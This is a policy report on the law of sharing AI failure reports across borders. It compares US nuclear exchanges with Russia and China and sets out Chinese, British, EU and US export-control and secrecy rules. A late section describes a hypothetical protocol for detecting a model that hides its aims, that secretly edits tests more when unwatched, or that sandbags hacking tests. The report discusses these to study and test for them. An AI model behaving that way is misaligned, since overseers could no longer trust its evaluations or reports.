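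The unpublished failure report would fit the middle category. An American AI company that shares such a report with a Chinese laboratory today has no official channel and cannot count on the laboratory to keep it confidential. An agreement like this one would provide both a channel and a promise of confidentiality. It would not help anyone share the military test record if officials had classified it.

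### What the engineers did in Russia

The laboratories held at least eight workshops and many smaller meetings in the agreement's first five years. Participants discussed lightning, fires near nuclear sites, damaged weapons and employees who might steal or sabotage a warhead. At Sarov in June 2000, Lawrence Livermore specialists described using dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, to dissolve explosives stuck to other warhead parts, and the Russians said that the United States "has given us a gift".

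Sandia and its counterpart in Moscow each built a system for monitoring warheads in their containers, then tested each other's. Russian military specialists later tried the Russian system in storage, on trucks and on trains, and the Russian military then used some of the technology at its own sites.

The two governments extended the agreement in 2000 and added a deliberately vague sentence on warhead dismantlement. The laboratories relied on that sentence to study how inspectors might confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead. This work involved more institutions and came closer to secret information. Russian authorities rejected a proposal for joint computer modeling of dismantlement. According to Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons scientist, politicians told his institute in 2003 to sign no new contracts.

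The agreement lapsed in 2005, and participants still disagree about why. Many Americans blame tighter Russian security, while some Russians blame American demands about who would be liable if something went wrong. Several Sandia veterans think the program lost its focus on safety when it took on arms control. All three could have contributed, since governments have less reason to compromise over liability when a program becomes more sensitive and less clearly useful. The laboratories finished their remaining projects by 2009. A broader agreement on nuclear research followed in September 2013, but the two sides suspended it during the Ukraine crisis, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015).

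### Safeguards work with China

Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1980s, and in 1990 a group from the laboratory toured China's nuclear test site. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes how these contacts grew into an official program. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and was one of the program's main advocates.

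In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories. That October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the main site of the academy that designs China's warheads. The visitors did not know that the academy carried out a nuclear test at its distant test site that same week.

Hecker and the Chinese hosts wanted the program to include warhead safety. Los Alamos had concluded earlier that year that China relied mostly on careful handling to prevent accidents. Its warheads did not seem to have "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, so the Americans never got to work with China on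 warhead safety, which was at the center of the Russian agreement.

The China program was based on letters between the Energy Department, the State Department and the directors of the participating institutions. Prindle (1998), writing from inside Sandia, describes how the program was reviewed in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. American scientists had to coordinate their contacts with the Chinese with a group of officials from six agencies, chaired by the State Department. A committee of Chinese weapons scientists approved China's part. The United States sent no money to China, although it paid for much of the work in Russia.

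The Americans and Chinese began holding workshops in 1996. At one in Beijing in August 1997, the Americans explained how weapons scientists help the US government decide which nuclear technology to control. Eighteen scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new rules on exporting nuclear technology the same week.

The main project was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998. American and Chinese scientists equipped a vault containing nuclear material to show Chinese officials how to protect and account for such material. China supplied the building, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans supplied intrusion sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. This was close to sharing a method but not the results, because the Americans could demonstrate the system without learning how much material China had elsewhere.

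### The Cox report

The Cox Committee first investigated American advice to China on rocket failures, then extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories in October 1998. Its classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. According to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), the exchange program with China ended after the committee alleged that China was using scientific exchanges to get such secrets. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and Beijing cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

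The espionage behind the report was real. An informant who approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 had shown that China held detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in 1999 and found, according to Hecker's summary, that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably used it to speed up its own designs rather than to copy American ones.

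The evidence against the exchange program itself is much weaker. The informant came forward before the first workshop, so the program's workshops and joint projects cannot have been the source, although earlier visits could have been. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with mishandling restricted information but never with passing it to China, and Lee pleaded guilty to one count. The Jeremiah panel advised the government to assess the laboratories' foreign contacts separately, because those contacts might help with safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says the government ignored this advice.

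In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, wrote to propose resuming exchanges with China. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research, wanted the letter to state that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian refused to compromise, partly because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and now thought that their famous weapons scientists had succeeded by theft. Work on nuclear security resumed with China's civilian institutes, but the weapons scientists mostly stayed out of it.

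### Why one program lasted longer

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement between governments, renewable every five years | Letters between departments and institutions |
| Subjects | Warhead safety, security and dismantlement | Nuclear material, treaty monitoring, export controls |
| Review | Joint committee of energy and defense officials | Six American agencies; a separate Chinese committee |
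| Political cover | Support from both presidents | A State Department request and a few senior allies |
| End | Agreement lapsed in 2005; projects finished by 2009 | Stopped after the Cox report in 1999 |

The Russia program covered warheads and still outlasted the China program, which covered locks and alarms for storage rooms, so the sensitivity of the subjects does not explain the difference. Weak review does not explain it either, because the China program had so much American oversight that Hecker complained of losing the close ties built with Chinese weapons scientists.

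A formal agreement helped because it gave both defense ministries a role and set a date for deciding whether to continue. But either government could withdraw with six months' notice, and the laboratories had worked with Russia for more than a year before they had any agreement.

Support from national leaders best explains the difference between the Russia and China programs. In 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their warhead stockpiles and their safety, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994). Clinton then approved the National Security Council's *PDD-47* (1996), a directive on working with Russia on stockpile safety and the nuclear test ban. Russia Matters notes that leaders in both countries kept supporting the wider effort to secure Soviet weapons even when they disagreed on other issues. The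 China program depended more on individuals such as Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official who left in 1997.

Espionage alone did not necessarily end an exchange. Negotiations on the warhead agreement began in February 1994 and continued even though the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow since 1985, that same month. The comparison with China is imperfect because Ames did not work at a weapons laboratory. Washington also feared losing track of Russian warheads much more than anything it expected to go wrong in China.

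The Russians were also closer than the Chinese to being the Americans' equals. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China had conducted only about 45, so critics could easily say that China had everything to gain. Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister, warned at Hecker's roundtable that people become suspicious when only one side benefits.

### Accidents, help and what each side gained

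Participants worried about giving away secrets by mistake, and sometimes found it hard even to explain the worry. In 1988, when American and Soviet scientists prepared to measure each other's nuclear tests, the Soviet side feared that the measuring cables would also pick up secret signals, but could not easily say which ones without revealing something. The scientists solved this by filtering out high frequencies, which they did not need for the measurement.

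China's nuclear testing institute had a similar worry and refused a joint study that Americans proposed, according to Prindle. The study would have examined ground tremors from mining in both countries, to help monitors tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The institute feared that the data would let someone calculate the size of China's past tests. None of the participants' accounts describes a leak through either program, though a participant might not know of one or be free to mention it.

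The exchanges probably gave some help to both rivals' weapons programs. Ryabev said joint work on basic physics and computing had a "positive impact" on the Russian scientists who maintained the country's warheads, although it did not provide solutions they could apply directly to that work. Hecker thinks China cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories worked, and says it later rebuilt its own weapons complex along similar lines. But the safeguards program can have contributed only a small part of that, because China also learned from published American work, from scientists who had trained in the United States, and from Russian weapons institutes, which kept cooperating with China after the Americans stopped.

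In return, Americans saw parts of China's weapons complex that no outsider had described to them before, but they lost that access in 1999. The exchanges with Russia gave them some confidence about safety. John Ruminer, who led the American delegation to Sarov in 2000, left convinced that Russian dismantlement procedures, including the paperwork, were as strict as American ones.

The benefits to China's nuclear security are harder to establish. Hecker found lax or nonexistent safety and security practices at a civilian institute in 1994 and saw them improve dramatically over some 40 later visits to China. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes cooperation greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, but he admits he does not know how many of the improvements reached military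 sites, because the Americans had lost contact with the people who ran them.

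## Chinese, British and European rules on sending AI research abroad

The Americans proposed the study of mining tremors, but China's nuclear testing institute turned it down. An exchange of AI research would also need permission on both sides. A Chinese engineer who wants to describe a model's failure to an American has to check at least four sets of rules. British and European researchers have fewer to check, but American rules can also apply to some of what they send.

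### China's export controls

The National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) put China's export controls into a single statute. It covers dual-use items, military products and nuclear items, along with technical data about them. Under the law, an export occurs when someone sends a controlled item abroad or when a Chinese citizen or organization provides one to a foreigner.

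Under Chinese law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can be an export wherever the two people are, according to Winston & Strawn's *To Which Points of the Export Control Law Should We Pay Attention*. The law firm gives the example of a Chinese company handing a foreigner in China a USB drive of restricted technology. If a Chinese engineer who used to work for a chipmaker in Beijing has lunch with an American in California, anything the engineer says about the chipmaker's controlled technology may be an export under Chinese law, and the American's reply may be one under American law.

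Exporters need a license for items on China's control list, and for any unlisted item that they know, or should know, might endanger China's "national security or interest". The American rules mostly tie such requirements to particular recipients and uses, which a company can check one at a time, whereas a Chinese laboratory has to guess what officials would consider a national interest. If the laboratory reports that a leading Chinese model is easy to manipulate, officials might treat the flaw as a risk to the country or as an ordinary software bug. Officials must tell an exporter who asks whether an item is controlled, but the law sets no deadline beyond "in a timely manner".

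Chinese officials can also tell an exporter that it needs a license, as BIS does with an is-informed letter. They can put a temporary control on an unlisted technology for up to two years. Someone who exports a controlled item without a license can be fined 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000), even if no one paid for the item. According to China Justice Observer (2020), exporters may also face criminal charges, and China can hold people outside the country liable.

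China has also begun to ban dual-use exports to particular countries' armed forces. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026) explains that a January 2026 ban covers dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. A 2024 announcement banned dual-use exports to American military users. Several leading American AI companies have Pentagon contracts, so a Chinese laboratory might reasonably wonder whether they count as military users.

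### The technology catalogue

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it either prohibits or restricts by requiring a license, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The Taipei Times (2020) reported that an exporter of restricted technology needs one permit before negotiating and another before the transfer. A Chinese laboratory might therefore need official permission just to discuss terms with an American partner. The Export Control Law also applies to any technology in the catalogue that is dual-use, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025).

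The July 2025 version seems to reflect what China was proud of at different times. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, includes fireworks, acupuncture points and satellite encryption. Most of the AI entries concern language, such as speech recognition and exam grading for Chinese and minority languages. Officials added another, on recommendation algorithms, in August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

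The entry on recommendation algorithms mentions technology for learning users' preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also learns people's preferences, but the entry is about choosing what content to show each user, so it probably does not cover a method for making a chatbot more honest.

The security entries are a bigger problem for failure reports. China restricts the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities and for writing malicious code, and it prohibits the export of some security technology that involves state secrets, including threat detection. A report on a model that flatters its users would not match these entries, but one on a model that taught itself to break into servers could easily match the entry on vulnerabilities, because the useful part of the report is how the model got in.

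### Data and state secrets

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, regulates data according to how much damage its loss or misuse could do. Companies may need a government security review before they send "important data" abroad. "Core data", which concerns national security and the foundations of the economy, gets stricter protection. Fines for sending important data abroad unlawfully can reach 10 million yuan.

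China made its data export rules easier to follow in March 2024. A company now has to submit data for review as important data only if officials have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important. Data from academic cooperation can leave the country without a review if it contains no important data or personal information. A failure report about a homework chatbot would usually qualify for this exemption. A report about a model that helps run a power grid might include details of the grid, which officials may well have designated as important.

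The law also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval. If a Chinese model caused an accident in the United States, its developer would need approval before sending logs stored in China to American prosecutors.

Chinese cybersecurity rules that took effect the same month may cause more trouble. They forbid people to give unpublished details of a flaw in a networked product to anyone abroad except the product's maker. It is unclear whether a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards counts as such a flaw. If it does, a laboratory in Beijing could privately warn an American company about a weakness in that company's model, but not about the same weakness in the laboratory's own model.

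State secrets are a narrower category. LexisNexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines them as matters that vitally affect national security and interests, that officials have identified by legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a given time. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a comparison of the Chinese texts, shows that the 2010 version defined them in much the same way. The law lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret. As in the United States, a private company's report does not become secret just because it would interest a foreign army. But a Chinese military test record would almost certainly be secret, and the Export Control Law would probably cover it too.

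The 2024 revision of China's State Secrets Law added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* warns that the law does not define them clearly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* describes the risk as smaller, because the category applies mainly to government agencies and related bodies, and a 2005 law already required civil servants to protect work secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* also predicts that the revision will matter mostly to agencies and to companies with access to state secrets.

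The less alarming interpretation is probably right for a private AI company. However, state universities and institutes do much of China's AI safety research, and their staff advise ministries. If a researcher hears at a ministry meeting that a popular model failed a safety test, the result could be a work secret. The researcher then could not safely repeat it to an American colleague, even if the model's developer wouldn't mind.

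### Limits on travel

In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets. Leading experts now need Beijing's permission even for short private trips abroad, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (September 2026), a report in the Slovenian computer magazine *Monitor*. The requirement applies to start-up founders and top researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and has been extended to their spouses and children. It is unclear how many people this covers or how often Beijing refuses.

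The Chinese border rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 are better documented. Citizens who break technology export rules can be banned from leaving China if the violation endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the measures would not affect ordinary travelers. That may be true, but a researcher unsure whether a conference talk counts as a technology export now has more to lose by guessing wrong.

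Zhang reported in *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision* that the draft of the 2024 law required state employees with access to state secrets to get approval before traveling, even for a period after they left the job.

A researcher who cannot travel can still publish papers and join video calls, but loses the close contact that engineers needed to share complex nuclear safety devices. If an American laboratory also bars Chinese researchers from its newest models, the two countries' restrictions can block the same visit.

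Moving a company abroad does not necessarily free its technology from Chinese control. In April 2026, China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots.

### The October 2026 proposals

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposed additions include core technology for large language models, AI agents, AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and AI systems that write malicious code, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministries took comments until November 15, so the final version may differ.

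China's proposals classify models by their training data and users. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work. One researcher quoted in the article summarized the scheme as a ban for "core" large models and licenses for "important" ones. A laboratory would need to know which label applied to its model before judging whether an alignment method developed for that model was part of the controlled technology.

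The commerce ministry said it wanted to stop people from using AI to attack sensitive systems and that the revision was not aimed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). It also said most AI technology would remain free to export. Joint research using overseas resources and work on international standards could qualify for easier treatment, such as automatic licenses. This is promising for alignment research because both countries could develop safety tests through a standards body, although possible eligibility for easier treatment is not an exemption.

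The ministries began collecting information before the final version was issued. Since October 16, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. The requirement covers transfers of ownership and licenses to use technology abroad. A laboratory that emails one failure report to a colleague may be doing neither, but a longer research partnership would probably involve some kind of license.

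### Open weights and hosted models

China's published models are its largest contribution to foreign alignment research. The emergent misalignment experiments, for example, relied partly on a Qwen model. The October proposals would not restrict technology that has entered the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper.

It is less clear whether a developer needs a license to publish controlled technology for the first time. The ministry exempts technology that is already public, but it also offers simplified licensing for "open-source technology exports", according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the exemption covered every open release, nobody would need the simplified license. Perhaps a developer would need an automatic license for the first release, and everyone could share the technology freely afterward. Or the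 ministry may have meant the simplified license for something else, such as technical help for foreigners who use an open model.

The proposals also exempt access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces, but they cover installing a controlled model on a customer's computers abroad. A Chinese laboratory could therefore let American researchers question its closed model over the internet but might need a license to send them the weights. The US government took nearly the opposite position in June 2026, when it restricted hosted access by all foreigners in a letter to Anthropic.

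Beijing might still move toward the American position. In July 2026 officials met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). AsiaOne notes that the talks also covered unreleased models. These are the models that safety researchers would most like to test before release.

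President Xi Jinping called for more open source in a speech that same month, which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that China has not decided how to balance the two goals. The October proposals fit that reading quite well, because they protect past releases without promising much about future ones.

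For now, a Chinese laboratory can send abroad a published method and a test model whose weights are already public. It can probably send an unpublished report on an ordinary chatbot's flattery or hidden mistakes, though the clause on national interests leaves some doubt. It would probably need permission to send a report on hacking or the weights of an advanced closed model. It cannot send the military test record.

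### British and European controls

Google DeepMind is based in London and the AI company Mistral in Paris, so British and European rules apply to a good deal of frontier research. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 sets the European Union's dual-use controls, and each member state issues its own licenses. Britain kept an older EU regulation when it left the Union and uses it alongside its Export Control Order 2008.

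Britain and the EU mostly control technology on a list, and as in the United States, the entries generally cover only "required" technology. The European list now covers AI processors, according to MLex's *EU's dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies*. Britain also has some controls of its own, listed in a separate schedule of the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025). Neither list appears to have an entry for language models in general or for alignment methods.

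Under both the European regulation and the British order, emailing listed technology to China counts as an export, and so does giving someone in China access to it on a server in Paris. A phone call counts under the European regulation if the speaker describes the technology, and under the British order if the speaker reads out a document containing it or describes the document closely enough to have the same effect.

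Neither Britain nor the EU has a general deemed export rule, so a researcher in London can explain listed technology to a Chinese colleague in person without a license, unless there is reason to think it will be used for weapons of mass destruction. The colleague would need a license to then email the details from London to Beijing.

Universities also face restrictions beyond export rules. Britain requires Chinese researchers, among others, to pass a security check before studying or working on certain sensitive technical subjects. In France, some laboratories are restricted zones that foreign researchers cannot enter without government approval. In 2022 the British government used a law on foreign investment to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The law applied because it covers rights to use technology as well as purchases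 of companies.

### The exemption for science

Both systems exempt technology in the public domain, which anyone may pass on, subject only to copyright. They also exempt "basic scientific research", which seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly aimed at a practical goal.

The European exemption depends on the purpose of the research, whereas the American exclusion depends on whether the team plans to publish it. A study of how language models represent truth might qualify in Paris even if the laboratory never published it, while a study of how to stop one company's chatbot from lying probably would not, even if the researchers planned to publish it. Since few alignment methods are on the control list, most teams will never need the exemption.

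European export controls could matter for biological testing of AI models. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before publishing a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Fouchier applied under protest and received the license, and *Science* published the paper. A Dutch court later sided with the government and rejected the argument that the work was basic research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a license.

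An alignment team in Amsterdam could need an export license to publish a model's detailed instructions for modifying a virus. Unlike the United States, the Dutch government holds that technology on the export control list is not in the public domain until it is published, so publishing it can be an export.

### Military users in China

Even unlisted technology can need a license if it is going to an army. In May 2022 Britain added China to the destinations covered by its military end-use controls and widened those controls. By notifying the exporter, the government can now require a license for almost any unlisted item that may be for the armed forces, police or security services of a listed country. A British company that sends a failure report to a Chinese military academy might hear nothing, or the government might write to tell it to stop.

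It is less certain whether the European Union's controls on military uses apply to China. The EU regulation lets authorities control unlisted items for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, which it defines as one imposed by a Council decision or common position, or by certain international bodies. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but heads of government imposed it by declaration after the Tiananmen Square killings, so on a strict reading it does not count.

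The European definition of military use is also narrower than the British one. It mostly covers building things into weapons, or using equipment to make, test or maintain them. A report on why a chatbot flatters officers at a headquarters would be hard to fit under this definition. France could still use other powers in the regulation, such as national controls to protect public security.

Export rules more clearly cover a report on a weapon's AI, because Britain and the EU states keep separate military lists that include technology for the listed weapons. A British company would need a license to send China the report on the drone that mistakes ambulances for missile launchers, and would be unlikely to get one.

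### One failure report, three cities

Suppose laboratories in London, Paris and Beijing each find that their chatbot hides its mistakes after a certain kind of training. Each writes an unpublished report on how this happened and how its engineers fixed it. The London and Paris laboratories want to send their reports to China, and the Beijing laboratory wants to send its report to California.

| | London to China | Paris to China | Beijing to California |
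|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone, to a university | Probably no license | Probably no license | Probably no license, with some doubt about national interests |
| With working instructions for making ricin | License | License | Probably a license |
| The report alone, to the other country's armed forces | License if the government says so | Probably no license unless France uses a national power | Banned if it contains dual-use technology |
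| A conversation with a foreign colleague in the same city | No license | Usually no license | Same rules as sending it abroad |

The recipients would learn the same thing from all three reports, but the Chinese laboratory has by far the hardest time being sure that it may send one. This is because Chinese rules let officials decide afterward that unlisted research affected the national interest, not because China lists more alignment research. An engineer who guessed wrong may be unable to leave the country.

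If the report's transcripts quote real users, European, British and Chinese privacy laws all restrict sending those users' personal data abroad, even if the transcripts raise no security concern. The laboratories can usually solve this by removing names and other identifying details, or by reproducing the failure with invented users.

### When American rules follow the report

Now suppose the report comes from California and the company's London office forwards it to China. Unpublished American technology stays under the US dual-use rules wherever it goes, so forwarding the report is a "reexport" under those rules, and the London office must satisfy both the British and US governments. If the report is EAR99, the office can probably send it to an ordinary university in Shanghai without a license from either government. It would need a BIS license to send it to Zhipu, as the California office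 would.

If researchers in London write the report themselves about a model developed in London, the Entity List does not apply to it. The company could lawfully send Zhipu this British report but not a nearly identical American one. The rules depend on where technology comes from, which produces a fairly strange result if their purpose is to keep the information from Zhipu.

Many reports will combine foreign and American technology. Foreign technology that incorporates American technology generally comes under the US rules for China if the controlled American part makes up more than 25% of its value. Only parts that would need a license for China count toward the 25%. Most failure reports contain no such parts, so their controlled share is zero. Where a report does contain them, the share is hard to calculate, because a few paragraphs of an unsold report have no obvious value. If some of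 the American technology is controlled, the company must send BIS a one-time report on its calculation before relying on the 25% limit.

If the London office tells a Chinese employee about controlled technology from California, BIS may treat this as an export to China under American rules, even though Britain does not regulate the conversation. American citizens in the office remain US persons, so they would need a license to support Chinese military intelligence even if the research were entirely British. The American arms-export rules have no 25% allowance, so a British report on a targeting system that includes any American technical data needs the State Department's permission before it goes to another country.

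These rules limit what the UK AI Security Institute could pass between the United States and China. The institute can send a Chinese laboratory its published tests, and could share some of its own unpublished results if British rules and its agreements with developers allowed. But if Anthropic or OpenAI gives the institute an unpublished account of a model's failure, that account remains subject to American export controls, and a Chinese laboratory that wanted it would still have to ask the American company. The institute's staff are also civil servants, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for them to disclose certain information about defense or international relations if the disclosure would be damaging.

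## The 2026 plan for the United States and China to exchange AI testing practices

The UK AI Security Institute cannot freely pass American companies' unpublished results to China, so the United States and China would have to arrange such an exchange themselves. They began discussing one in 2026.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. They kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Xi Jinping arrived for a state visit three days after the meeting.

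### What the two governments announced

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of results from the visit, places AI seventh. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

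The White House announcement uses almost the same words as the Chinese one, and neither mentions testing. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American version has "super intelligence" where the Chinese version has "AI", and schedules the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list does not use it.

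China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials therefore discuss AI safety and negotiate tariffs. By contrast, the 1994 warhead safety agreement with Russia had a committee from the energy and defense ministries, whose staff knew the technical work.

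Bessent added testing to the plan on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a report based on the Treasury's release of the speech, lists three things he expected from the dialogue: exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release, exchanging practices for keeping human judgment in command, and a direct channel for warnings. On the first, he said "we also expect to exchange best practices", according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was only the US side's expectation, and Bessent did not say which practices he meant, who would share them or whether companies would take part.

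### What happened in November

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the new understanding would work by November 28. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase is vague.

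The leaders still disagreed about how far to go. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The leaders' conversation arguably counts as the exchange due in November, since the September announcements promised only an exchange of views. There is no public evidence of the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a shared test, a working group or a date for either, though officials may have traded documents privately.

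### A protocol for testing whether a model hides its aims

The two countries could plausibly exchange a written procedure for testing whether a model hides its aims. Testers might give a model a programming task that it can pass honestly or by secretly editing the test that checks its work. They run the task 500 times with a notice that an auditor will read the logs, and 500 times without the notice. If the model cheats in 3 of the first 500 runs and 41 of the second 500, its behavior depends on whether it is told about the auditor. The testers then ask the model what it did and compare its answers with the logs. Finally, they repeat everything on a model that researchers have trained to hide an aim, to check that the procedure catches a known case.

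American law treats this protocol very differently depending on where it comes from.

If the whole procedure is already in published papers, nobody needs an export license to give it to China. An American official could hand it over in Shenzhen, and a company engineer could email it to Zhipu, even though Zhipu is on the Entity List. An American would still need a Commerce Department license to teach it to Chinese military intelligence, or a State Department license to help fit it to a weapon, as with any published method.

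A company's unpublished version might include the exact wording most likely to make a model cheat, the score at which engineers delay a release, and transcripts of the company's own model misbehaving. As with the unpublished failure report, the company could probably send this version to an ordinary Chinese ministry or university without a license, except for any transcript that matches an entry on the control list.

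Who sees the document matters more than what it contains. If the Chinese delegation includes a scientist from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List, the company needs a BIS license before showing that scientist the document. China chooses its own delegation, so the company might not know which rule applies until it sees the names.

American officials cannot simply bring the document to the exchange on the company's behalf if the company gave it in confidence to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a business's confidential information without legal authorization, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. In practice, the officials would ask the company for consent, and the company might well refuse to show its release standards to a competitor's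 government.

Suppose the National Security Agency, while running the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, finds that some models deliberately score badly on hacking tests, and writes a protocol to detect this. An official with authority over the information would have to declassify the protocol or approve its disclosure to China. Approval would follow the intelligence agencies' disclosure rules if the protocol counts as intelligence, or the National Disclosure Policy if it counts as military information. If the protocol describes tests of a particular weapon, the arms-export rules would also apply.

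Classification covers the information as well as the document, so rewriting the protocol in plainer words does not make it unclassified. But cleared staff could write a version without the secret parts and submit it for review. The nuclear weapons agency did something similar when it gave Anthropic an unclassified list of warning signs. For the hidden-aims protocol, the staff might keep the method of comparing watched and unwatched runs and remove the hacking tasks. The result would look a lot like the public version, so there may be little reason to start from the secret one.

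### Five legal routes

| Route | Who has to agree | Which version it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The protocol's owner | Company | Every developer can train a model to pass |
| License | BIS, after other departments review | Company | Covers only the named sender and recipients |
| New license exception | BIS | Company | BIS can withdraw it, and listed recipients need special mention |
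| Agreement between governments | Both governments | Public or company | Does not cancel either country's other laws |
| Declassification or approved disclosure | Officials responsible for the secret | Classified | Slow, and China is a poor candidate |

Publication is legally the easiest route, but it damages this kind of test more than most, because a model trained on the published task may recognize it and behave well. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the method and keeping the tasks private. Each country could then write its own tasks, but the two could no longer compare scores directly.

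A license lets a company share the private tasks with a chosen recipient. Under the dual-use rules (EAR), the government is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, which is workable for a planned exchange but too slow for an urgent warning. Most recipients do not need a license, and companies are unlikely to get one for many recipients on the Entity List because BIS presumes denial.

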